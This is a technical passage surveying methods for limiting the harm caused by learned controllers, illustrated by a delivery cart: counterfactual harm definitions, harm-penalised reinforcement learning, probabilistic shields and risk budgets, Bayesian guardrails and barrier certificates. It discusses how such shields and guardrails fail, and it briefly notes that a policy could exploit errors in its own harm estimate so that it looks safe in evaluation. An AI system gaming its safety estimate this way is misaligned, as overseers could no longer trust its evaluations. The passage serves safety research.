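To get a single figure for the harm rate, the designer has to add assumptions about how outcomes arise. The usual way to write them down is a *structural causal model*, in which a fixed equation determines each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. All the randomness is in the noise terms, so once their values are set, the model determines the outcome of every action, including those nobody took.

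The comparison depends on the model's equations, as two models of state C show. In both, the noise U represents the patch of floor under the wheels and is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the first model, the cart hits a shelf whenever U is below 0.10, whichever action it takes. In the second, a coasting cart hits the shelf when U is below 0.10, and a braking cart hits it when U is above 0.90. Both models give each action a violation probability of 0.10.

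Now suppose that the cart brakes and hits a shelf, and an engineer wants to know whether it would have hit the shelf by coasting. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** The engineer uses what happened to update the noise. A collision after braking means that U was below 0.10 in the first model and above 0.90 in the second.
2. **Action.** The engineer replaces braking with coasting and leaves the rest of the model alone.
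3. **Prediction.** The engineer computes the outcome from the updated noise. The coasting cart hits the shelf in the first model and misses it in the second.

The first model thus gives a harm rate of 0 and the second a harm rate of 0.10, and no trial could distinguish them, so the equations have to come from another source. Physics can provide part of them for a cart, because the friction of a patch of floor affects braking and coasting in known ways, and a simulator can replay the same patch under both actions. Nobody has equations of that quality for a patient.

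In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) treat an AI system as if it chose its actions using a structural causal model. They report that an outside observer cannot work out from behaviour alone how harmful the system estimates its decisions to be. An auditor who wants to check a controller's harm estimates therefore needs access to the model that produces them.

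### Harm measured against a default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson turn these three steps into a definition. Their opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, p_0 is 0.5 and p_a is 0.2 for both treatments, so both pass the relative condition with a margin of up to 0.3.

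Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of all patients, and half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated, so its harm rate is 0.1. This figure assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered untreated. Without this assumption, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

For an action a in context x with outcome y, and a default action ā, the definition of harm is

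h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

Here U is the utility to the person affected, and y* runs over the outcomes the default might have produced in the same case. The three steps give the probability. The maximum makes the harm zero in cases where the default would have been no better. Averaging over y gives the expected harm before acting. If U is 1 when the constraint holds and 0 when it does not, the expected harm is the harm rate in the table of four groups. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which generalizes p_0 − p_a = b − h.

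An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between an action with a small benefit and no harm and one with a large benefit and a large harm, as long as benefit minus harm is the same for both. Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ prefers treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, an agent with λ above 3 prefers no treatment, which scores 0.5.

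That last case is the main argument against a strict limit on the harm rate. Under a limit of 0.05, the clinic would have to withhold treatment 2, and 50 in every 100 patients would die instead of 20. If nobody can tell in advance which patients the treatment will kill, every patient would choose treatment 2 over no treatment. A patient has the same chance of survival under either treatment. The argument for limiting harm is that a death the doctor causes differs morally from one the disease causes. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason. For the cart, the distinction matters little if every collision damages the same owner's shelves, but it matters more if braking spares one worker and injures another.

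Limiting harm also differs from avoiding risk in general. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. It counts market swings against itself even though it did not cause them. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone never lowers her expected return, because losses she would have suffered anyway do not count against it.

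Richens and colleagues prove that no adjustment to the reward, such as scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, can replace a causal model in every environment. For any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the best policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is in practice.

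Their application concerns doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how far a given dose reduces symptoms, and they measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. A somewhat lower dose can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average effect by only 2 per cent, because the average effect is almost flat near its peak while the harm rises steeply. But the estimate of harm assumes that the model's noise term is the same for a patient at every dose, which the trials could not have tested.

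### Harm measured against a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a rival definition that replaces the default action with a *default utility* d, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for that person than d, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

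Causing has a technical meaning here. The simple test is whether the alternative would have led to the better outcome. Beckers and colleagues also allow the test to hold some other facts fixed as they actually were, to handle cases where one cause acts before another can. For example, suppose a military drone bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so the simple test finds no harm. But if the test holds fixed that the rebels did not kill them, they would have lived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them. In the table of four groups, the refugees belong to the group that is lost either way, which the harm rate does not count.

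Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict on such cases with an extended definition that follows only certain causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the paths, which gives the modeller considerable freedom to adjust the result.

The two definitions also differ on whether the default action can do harm. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, it never does, just as it always passes the relative condition with a margin of zero. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, to which the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero under the definition of Richens and colleagues, though most people would say that the drug harmed the patient. With a default utility, the prescription counts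 as harmful because the patient ends up below d and would have been better off without the drug.

Comparing with doing nothing and comparing with a default utility again give different results when a car can only reduce an injury. Bob is in the driver's seat of a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds if it does nothing, and he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, with a utility of 0.5, where 0 is the severe injury he would have suffered in the collision and 1 is no injury. Compared with doing nothing, steering into the fence brought a benefit of 0.5 and no harm. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, alerting him was a third option, and compared with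 that option the harm is strict. The definition shows that the dispute is about which actions were available, but does not resolve it.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, measures harm as the shortfall from d or from the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. Where a 20 per cent tip is customary, d for a waiter is 0.2. A diner who leaves 5 per cent causes a harm of 0.15, even if the diner had been considering a tip of 30 per cent. Setting d lets the modeller separate harm from a mere failure to help, which is the distinction at issue in the omission problem.

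Richens and colleagues reply that the default-utility definition labels some harmless actions as harmful, and that it takes too much computation for anything but small models. It could not handle the dose-response model, for example, in which doses and outcomes vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in general, but expect that the models people need for questions of harm will be small.

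The default action is a more useful reference point than the default utility for a condition that a controller checks before each action. The controller has to choose among the available actions, and comparing them with a level of well-being that none of them can reach does not help it choose. The default utility suits an investigation after an accident, when the people involved want to know whether the system harmed someone even though it did exactly what its designers intended.

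### Estimating the harm rate with an assumed correlation

Li and colleagues build the harm rate into reinforcement learning. They illustrate this with four invented patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two successive times. The example specifies every patient's outcome under both treatments, so the harm rate can be calculated. Surgery has the higher total outcome at both times, so a policy that maximises the total always operates and achieves 18 + 12 = 30. But at each time surgery leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have, a harm rate of 1/2. Operating first and then giving medication yields 18 + 11 = 29 and halves the average harm rate to 1/4.

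Their harm rate for action a against a reference action a′ in state x is

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x),

where Y is a numerical outcome and higher is better. Any shortfall counts, however small. A second measure, the harm value, averages the size of the shortfall instead. Both compare outcomes at the current step only, so a treatment that makes a patient feel worse this month and much better next month counts as harmful.

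To estimate the harm rate from data that show one outcome per patient, Li and colleagues assume a *copula*, a function that joins two separate probability distributions into a joint one. They use a Gaussian copula, with normally distributed outcomes and a correlation ρ between what a patient would experience under a and under a′. The harm rate then has a simple formula:

HR(x; a, a′) = Φ((r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ), with σ = √(σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′).

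Here r is the mean outcome of an action in state x, σ_a and σ_a′ are the two standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Data can supply the means and standard deviations, but not ρ. If the action improves the mean outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | σ | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
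| −0.8 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The same data are therefore consistent with a harm rate of one in seventeen or nearly one in three. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ, which is sensible but covers only part of the uncertainty. The formula gives at most 0.31, at a correlation of −1. Kallus's bounds for numerical outcomes, which assume no copula, allow anything from 0 to about 0.62 for the same two distributions. At the upper end, most patients do slightly worse under the action and a minority do much better. No value of ρ can represent that pattern, because a Gaussian copula with normal outcomes makes the individual differences symmetrical around their mean.

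### Learning a policy that avoids harm

The algorithm first uses regression to estimate the mean and variance of the outcome for each state and action. It puts these into the formula to estimate the harm rate, then subtracts β times that rate from each recorded outcome. The weight β is how much outcome the designer would give up to avoid harm. The second stage applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard method for learning from recorded data, to the adjusted outcomes. This method repeatedly fits a function Q(x, a) to the adjusted outcome plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The final policy picks the action with the highest Q. Since the penalty changes only the data, a designer can combine it with other learning methods. The reference can also be a whole policy, called a default policy, instead of a fixed action.

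Li and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy for the penalised outcome. The bound has one term for errors in the estimated harm rate, one for the limited amount of data, and one for the arbitrary starting point of the iteration. The last term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The second guarantee bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best penalised policy. It requires that few states have a best action that is only slightly better than the next best.

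The second guarantee does not limit harm itself. If β is small, the best penalised policy may harm many people, and the learned policy will come close to matching it. Li and colleagues show that each β corresponds to some limit on total discounted harm, but the designer learns which limit only after finding the policy. Both guarantees also require estimates that converge on the true harm rate as data accumulate, and with the wrong ρ the estimates converge on a different value.

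The simulations used two artificial worlds, each with a single state variable and two actions. In the linear world, a policy trained without the penalty had a discounted outcome of 2.304 and an average magnitude of harm of 0.126. With β at 0.1, the outcome fell by 2 per cent to 2.264, and the harm fell by 44 per cent to 0.070. Raising β to 0.5 reduced the harm to 0.043 and the outcome to 1.712. Beyond that, the harm stayed at 0.043 while the outcome continued to fall, reaching 0.981 at a β of 0.9, which was worse than choosing actions at random (1.548). In the nonlinear world, a β of 0.9 reduced harm by 64 per cent and the outcome by 11 per cent.

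These results show that the algorithm can trade off outcome against harm, but they barely test the copula. In the linear world, the outcome is 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.6AX plus noise, where X is the state and A is 0 or 1. The noise is the same for both actions, so its correlation across them is 1, and Li and colleagues gave the algorithm that value. Choosing action 1 instead of action 0 therefore changes the outcome by exactly −0.6X. Action 1 is worse in every case when X is positive and better in every case when X is negative, so within a state the average comparison and the case-by-case comparison always agree.

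The second test used records of HIV treatment over 60 months for 8,916 synthetic patients, generated to resemble real ones. Li and colleagues grouped the drugs into four treatments, used one as the reference, and tried correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The ranges in the table cover all three correlations.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
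| Trained with β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
| Trained with β = 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Trained with β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 0.065 to 0.077 |
| Random treatment | 3.36 | 0.339 |
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 0.383 |

Li and colleagues say the two larger penalties reduce harm by approximately 70 per cent with a comparable outcome. In their figures, the reduction is 58 to 76 per cent, and the outcome is 13 to 19 per cent lower. That may still be a good trade-off, and the penalised policies do much better than the recorded treatment on both harm and outcome.

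The harm figures are less reliable than the outcome figures because they come from the same formula that the algorithm used in training. A policy that had learned to exploit an error in the formula would therefore also look safe in the evaluation. The evaluation reweights individual months from the records, so it assesses each policy in the states that patients reached under the old treatment rather than those they would reach under the new one. It is also unclear why the harm rate of the policy trained without the penalty is 0.268 at all three correlations, and why the rates for random and recorded treatment do not change either, when the formula generally gives a different harm rate for each value of ρ.

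## Setting the probability threshold

The harm rate depends on assumptions that no trial can check. A designer who cannot defend them has to work with the violation probabilities directly and decide how large p_a may be. The limit can be a fixed number, p_0 minus a margin, p_0 plus some slack, or a value that depends on the safest action available in the state. The table applies one rule of each kind to the cart, with coasting as the default.

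| Rule | Limit in state A | Passes in A | Limit in state B | Passes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap: p_a ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 | Coast, brake, swerve |
| Margin: p_a ≤ p_0 − 0.10 | 0.10 | Brake | −0.099 | None |
| Slack: p_a ≤ p_0 + 0.005 | 0.205 | Coast, brake, swerve | 0.006 | Coast, brake |
| Safest action: p_a ≤ 2 × the lowest available | 0.10 | Brake | 0.002 | Coast, brake |

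No action can meet a margin of 0.10 when p_0 is below 0.10, so the learned controller would take over only in emergencies. That suits an emergency braking system, but not a cart that has to make deliveries. The slack of 0.005 hardly matters in state A. In state B it lets the cart brake at its delivery point, but it would also let the risk there rise sixfold. Only the last rule blocks swerving in state A and allows braking in both states.

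The effect of an absolute cap on reward depends on its level. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a delivery drone flying among buildings in gusty wind. They capped its probability of crashing within 20 steps at 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower caps led to fewer crashes during training. With a cap of 0, the drone flew the long way round the buildings. With either of the higher caps, it flew between them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a cap of 0 or no cap.

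### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the rule in the last row of the table, known as a *δ-shield*. For each action a they compute val(a), the violation probability if the system takes a now and then behaves as safely as it can. The lowest of these values in a state is optval. The shield permits an action when

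δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 every action does. The table uses δ = 0.5 and assumes that the cart's figures stay the same if it behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In state A, optval is 0.05. Braking passes because 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, while swerving gives 0.06 and coasting gives 0.10, so the shield blocks both.

The rule does not refer to a default, and in state A it blocks the default itself. It always permits the safest action, so the system always has at least one permitted action. But the rule compares risks by their ratio, which gives odd results at the extremes. If the safest action carries no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries some. If the safest action has a violation probability of 0.5 or more, δ = 0.5 blocks nothing, so the rule is most permissive when every action is dangerous.

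Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, looking ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four it stayed at zero, because ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. In a simulated warehouse, a fork-lift completed 16 per cent of its runs without a shield and 71 per cent with one at the eight crossings nearest the exit.

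They also propose lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. This automates what the owner is tempted to do, which is to raise the limit until the cart moves, but the cart may be stuck where extra risk is unacceptable.

The δ-shield doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 0.001 and each step offers an action that doubles it. With δ = 0.5 the shield permits each of these actions, and after ten steps a violation is certain. Jansen and colleagues also mention a stricter alternative, which assumes the worst possible later choices and caps the resulting probability of a violation. This would guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run, but it can leave the system with no permitted action.

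### From single actions to a whole run

The relative condition does better here if p_a assumes the default policy is followed after the action and both probabilities cover the period up to a fixed end time. The earlier argument from averages can be made into a proof by induction, which also shows the effect of slack.

Let V_k(s) be the violation probability when the cart is in state s with k steps left and follows the default policy to the end. Let L_k(s) be the same probability under the learned policy. Both are 1 once a violation has happened. If the cart takes action a and then follows the default, its violation probability is

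Q_k(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a leads to state s′. Suppose that every action the learned policy takes satisfies Q_k(s, a) ≤ V_k(s) + ε, where ε is the slack. The claim is that L_k(s) ≤ V_k(s) + kε.

- **No steps left.** Nothing more can happen, so L_0(s) and V_0(s) are equal, and the claim holds.
- **From k − 1 steps to k.** If the claim holds with k − 1 steps left, then

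L_k(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · L_{k−1}(s′)
≤ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [V_{k−1}(s′) + (k − 1)ε]
= Q_k(s, a) + (k − 1)ε
≤ V_k(s) + kε.

With ε = 0, the learned policy is no riskier than the default from any state. With ε > 0, its risk over T steps can exceed the default's by up to Tε. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this limit is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The actual increase can also be large. If the default is perfectly safe and each learned action adds an independent 0.001 risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

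To keep the total increase under 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the slack must be at most 0.00001 per step. A cart that checks its actions ten times a second takes that many steps in under two minutes. Over an eight-hour shift it takes 288,000 steps, so the slack would have to be about 0.00000003. No realistic test could measure a difference that small. The limit is less strict if the cart rarely uses the slack, because only the steps that use it add to the total.

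A margin also adds up, but in the opposite direction, because each learned action must reduce the remaining risk by at least m on average. These reductions can total at most p_0 on average, so if the cart coasts at all other times, its learned controller can act at most p_0/m times per run on average. For p_0 = 0.20 and m = 0.10, that limit is two. A margin therefore suits a decision that commits the cart to a whole manoeuvre rather than a check that it repeats many times a second.

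Risk also accumulates under absolute caps on single actions. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four decisions. Action A is always safe, action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the limit for the whole run is also 0.1. Their shield permits an action if safe behaviour afterwards would keep the risk within the limit. It therefore permits B every time, and an agent that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because a shield that allowed B only once would be harder to compute and would restrict the agent for past risks that caused no harm.

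### A risk budget for the whole run

A designer who wants a firm limit on risk over a whole run can have the system track the risk it has taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a budget q, which starts at the limit for the whole run. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to each state that might follow. The average of these budgets may not exceed q, and no state's budget may be less than the lowest violation probability achievable from that state, so an unsafe state always gets a budget of 1.

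In the example with four decisions, the budget q starts at 0.1. If the agent takes B, the unsafe state uses 0.1 × 1, the entire budget, so only A is available afterwards. If it takes A first, it still has the full 0.1 for later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent that observes the budget stays within the overall limit, even during training. The proof requires the designer to know the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions.

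The same method can enforce a relative condition. The budget would start at the default's violation probability for the whole run plus a slack of, say, 0.01. The violation probability is then at most 0.01 higher than the default's, however many steps the run has, and the cart can use the slack where it helps most, such as for braking at a delivery point.

A shield that only watches the agent cannot do this without sometimes interfering with an agent that was already within the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example, which amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. On either side, the agent then chooses between a safe action and one that leads to certain disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. An agent that takes the disastrous action on only one side, whether left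 or right, meets the limit. If the shield allows that action on both sides, it also allows an agent that takes it on both, whose risk is 1. If the shield blocks it on either side, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. The budget avoids this problem because the agent has to state in advance how much risk it will take on each side.

Heck and colleagues also describe shields that rely on assumptions about branches outside the present path. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on those branches and adds up the extra risk the agent takes on the present path. Once that total passes the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. This shield blocks few actions but gives a weak guarantee. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no avoidable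 risk.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The main objection to a relative condition is that it permits almost anything when the default is dangerous enough. On the winding road, where p_0 is close to 1, a manoeuvre with a 90 per cent chance of a crash passes. The condition also does not cover harm outside the stated constraint. Suppose the cart in state A could cut its violation probability to 0.01 by ramming a parked fork-lift. The constraint applies only to people and shelves, so ramming passes easily.

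A high crash probability can be acceptable if the only alternative is a near-certain crash. But the condition doesn't require the controller to look for a safer action, and it relies on an estimate of p_0. If that estimate is too high, an action more dangerous than doing nothing can pass. For example, if the true p_0 in state A were 0.02 instead of the estimated 0.20, swerving, with a crash probability of 0.12, would still pass despite being six times as dangerous as coasting.

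An absolute cap limits the damage from errors in p_0. If an action must satisfy both p_a ≤ 0.10 and p_a ≤ p_0, braking passes in state A and swerving fails. A mistake about p_0 then cannot admit an action with a violation probability above 0.10, although a mistake about p_a still can.

The cap does not block ramming the fork-lift, because ramming has a violation probability of only 0.01. A δ-shield would make matters worse. Ramming has the lowest violation probability, so the limit at δ = 0.5 falls to 0.02, which blocks braking and permits only ramming. The designer has to add the fork-lift to the constraint or set a separate limit on side effects, using a measure such as relative reachability. A broad limit covers harms that nobody thought to list, but it may also block harmless actions.

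Sometimes no action passes both the relative condition and the cap. With a margin of zero, this can happen only when p_0 exceeds the cap, because otherwise the default passes both. Könighofer and colleagues list three responses for a shield that finds no safe action: take a predefined action such as braking or landing, take the safest action available, or lower the safety requirement. Falling back on the default would be a mistake in state A, because the default there, coasting, is the most dangerous choice.

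A better rule drops the cap in such a state, where the default would exceed it anyway, but keeps the relative condition and the limit on side effects. Of the actions that remain, including the default, the cart takes the one with the lowest violation probability. In state A it brakes. The induction still holds because the chosen action is never riskier than the default. If the only action that would help has large side effects, the designer must decide beforehand whether the system may take it on its own or needs a person's approval.

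### When nobody knows the true model

So far the violation probabilities have come from a single model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* considers a system that has many candidate models, called theories, and updates its confidence in each as data arrive. The confidence in a theory before any data is its prior, and the updated confidence is its posterior. The aim is to find an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. This requires that the theories form a finite or infinite list that includes the true theory, and that the true theory's prior is above zero.

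Suppose the cart in state A has three theories about the floor. The figures are invented, and their averages match the ones used so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Violation probability if braking | If coasting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Damp | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.27 |
| Icy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

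If the floor is icy, the average of 0.05 understates the risk of braking by a factor of twelve. The paper's simplest bound instead multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the highest product. For braking, the products are 0.007 for dry, 0.0125 for damp and 0.03 for icy, so the bound is the icy theory's 0.60. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this bound. But the proof requires independent observations from a fixed source, which a controller seldom has because its actions affect what it observes next. The proof also does not establish how much data is enough.

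The other bounds don't assume independence. They rely on the result that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true theory's posterior never falls below η times its prior. The weaker bound divides the highest product by η times the true theory's prior. If each of the cart's theories has a prior of 1/3 and η is 0.05, this gives 0.03 / 0.0167 = 1.8. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here.

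The stronger bound ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it, then takes the highest harm probability among the theories kept. If α is less than η times the true theory's prior, the bound keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − η. For the cart, α must be below 0.0167, which keeps all three theories and again gives 0.60. With α = 0.10, the icy theory is dropped and the estimate falls to 0.05, but the guaranteed probability of keeping the true theory is then less than 0.70.

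### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these bounds on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has ten features that are either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to an arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts with equal confidence in each. If a reward exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this level at the average reward that the best arm typically offers, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

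Each guardrail compares its own estimate of the risk of an explosion with the threshold C. Small risks accumulate even under the "cheating" guardrail, which knows the true theory. If every chosen arm had a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93 per cent. A guardrail that used the average over theories prevented all deaths when C was small but allowed frequent deaths when C was larger, and generally earned less than the cheating one.

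The behavior of the guardrail based on the stronger bound depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and deaths were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low, even at larger values of C. Intermediate values of α performed much like the average. The guardrail based on the simplest bound, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the stronger bound with a low α.

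With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee at the 95 per cent level requires α to be below about 0.00005, so the proven guarantee applies only when the guardrail is extremely cautious. At larger values of α, the estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees, but the overestimates were mostly for less dangerous arms, where they matter least. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

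The system rejects too many actions because it uses the highest estimate in the set. A single pessimistic theory is enough to block an action, and some simple theories may remain plausible however much data the system collects. Rejecting the action can also prevent the system from gathering the evidence that would rule the pessimistic theory out. The paper lists this as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Computation is another obstacle, since finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

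### What a relative version would need

The bandit experiment tests an absolute condition in a setting where the only downside of inaction is lost reward. If a guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends without an explosion. The same caution would be dangerous in state A. The upper bound of 0.60 for braking is above any sensible cap and above the average p_0 of 0.20, so the guardrail would reject braking and the cart would coast.

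It is better to compare p_a and p_0 within each theory, subtracting p_0 from p_a and taking the largest difference in the set. For the cart this is −0.09, so braking passes with any margin up to 0.09. This comparison is valid whenever the set contains the true theory, so the paper's guarantee also applies to it. Comparing a cautious estimate of p_a with an average p_0 is the wrong test, because braking is safer than coasting under all three theories. Using an upper bound for p_a and a lower bound for p_0 would be valid, but it compares braking on ice (0.60) with coasting on a dry floor (0.10).

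The guarantee covers all steps at once, so errors about the theory do not add up over the steps, as slack does. If the cart takes only actions that pass this test with a margin of zero, and p_a and p_0 meet the requirements of the induction, then the probability of a violation during the run is at most η higher than under the default.

A relative version also needs theories that predict what happens under the default, and data to distinguish between those predictions. A cart that always brakes learns little about coasting, so two theories that agree about braking but disagree about coasting both stay in the set. The theory in which coasting is safer then determines whether the cart may brake. The designer may therefore have to collect data on the default beforehand, from a simulator or from records of an existing practice.

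## Deriving conditions on actions from barrier certificates

Every threshold so far limits a violation probability, and to compute that probability the designer has to predict the system's behaviour over the whole horizon. Control engineers often avoid this prediction by looking for a barrier certificate. This is a function of the state that is on one side of zero for the starting states, on the other side for the unsafe states, and cannot cross zero while the system runs. It gives a condition on single actions that a controller can check very quickly. The condition is absolute, and it takes some work to make it relative to taking no action.

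### The three conditions on a barrier certificate

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) set out the method in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. The state x of their system changes at the rate f(x, d), where d is an unknown disturbance within known limits. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B with three properties:

1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system may start.
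3. Wherever B(x) = 0, the rate of change of B as the system moves, (∂B/∂x) · f(x, d), is at most zero for every possible disturbance.

Suppose a trajectory started at a permitted state and later reached an unsafe one. B would be at most zero at the start and positive at the end. Since B changes continuously, it would have to rise through zero. The third property is there to prevent this, so nobody has to compute the trajectory. Lyapunov functions prove stability in a similar way. If a quantity keeps falling, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, we can conclude that the system settles down without solving for its motion.

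The third property is slightly too weak to guarantee safety. Suppose the state is a single number x that increases at a rate of 1, the starting states are at or below 0, and the unsafe states are above 0. The function B = x³ has all three properties, because its slope at x = 0 is zero, yet every trajectory crosses into the unsafe region. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version that prevents this by requiring the rate of change to be at most zero at every state, so B never rises. The stricter version rules out some valid certificates but makes the search easier. If the system's equations are polynomials, a computer can look for a polynomial B by trying to write each required inequality as a sum of squares, which can't be negative.

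In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) close the gap differently, by requiring the rate to be strictly negative wherever B = 0. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to steer a simulated car, and proved that the car never leaves a safe region around its path as long as it moves as their equations describe.

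### From checking a system to choosing its inputs

A barrier certificate applies to a finished system, whose controller is already part of f. To choose inputs, designers use a *control barrier function* h. By convention its sign is the opposite of B's, so h is at least zero in the states the system may occupy and negative outside them. At every state where h ≥ 0, some available input must keep h from falling too fast. For a controller that acts in steps, the usual rule is

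h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now),

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If h is 8 and α is 0.25, h may fall to 6 in one step and to 4.5 in the next. After k steps it is at least (1 − α)^k times its starting value, so it can approach zero but never pass it.

The rule can correct a learned controller without replacing it. At each step the learned policy proposes an input u_p, and the software solves

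minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to the barrier rule.

If u_p satisfies the rule, the software applies it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest input that does. In continuous time, the rule limits how fast h can fall. For most machines this limit is linear in the input, so finding the closest input is a *quadratic program*, which a small computer can solve many times a second.

### A car approaching a wall

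A car is 20 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. A suitable barrier function is

h = distance − v²/10,

which is the space that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. At the start h is 20 − 10 = 10.

The controller checks its input every half second. If the car coasts for that long, it ends up 15 metres from the wall at the same speed, so h = 15 − 10 = 5. If it brakes fully, it slows to 7.5 metres per second and covers 4.375 metres, so h = 15.625 − 5.625 = 10 and the spare room is unchanged.

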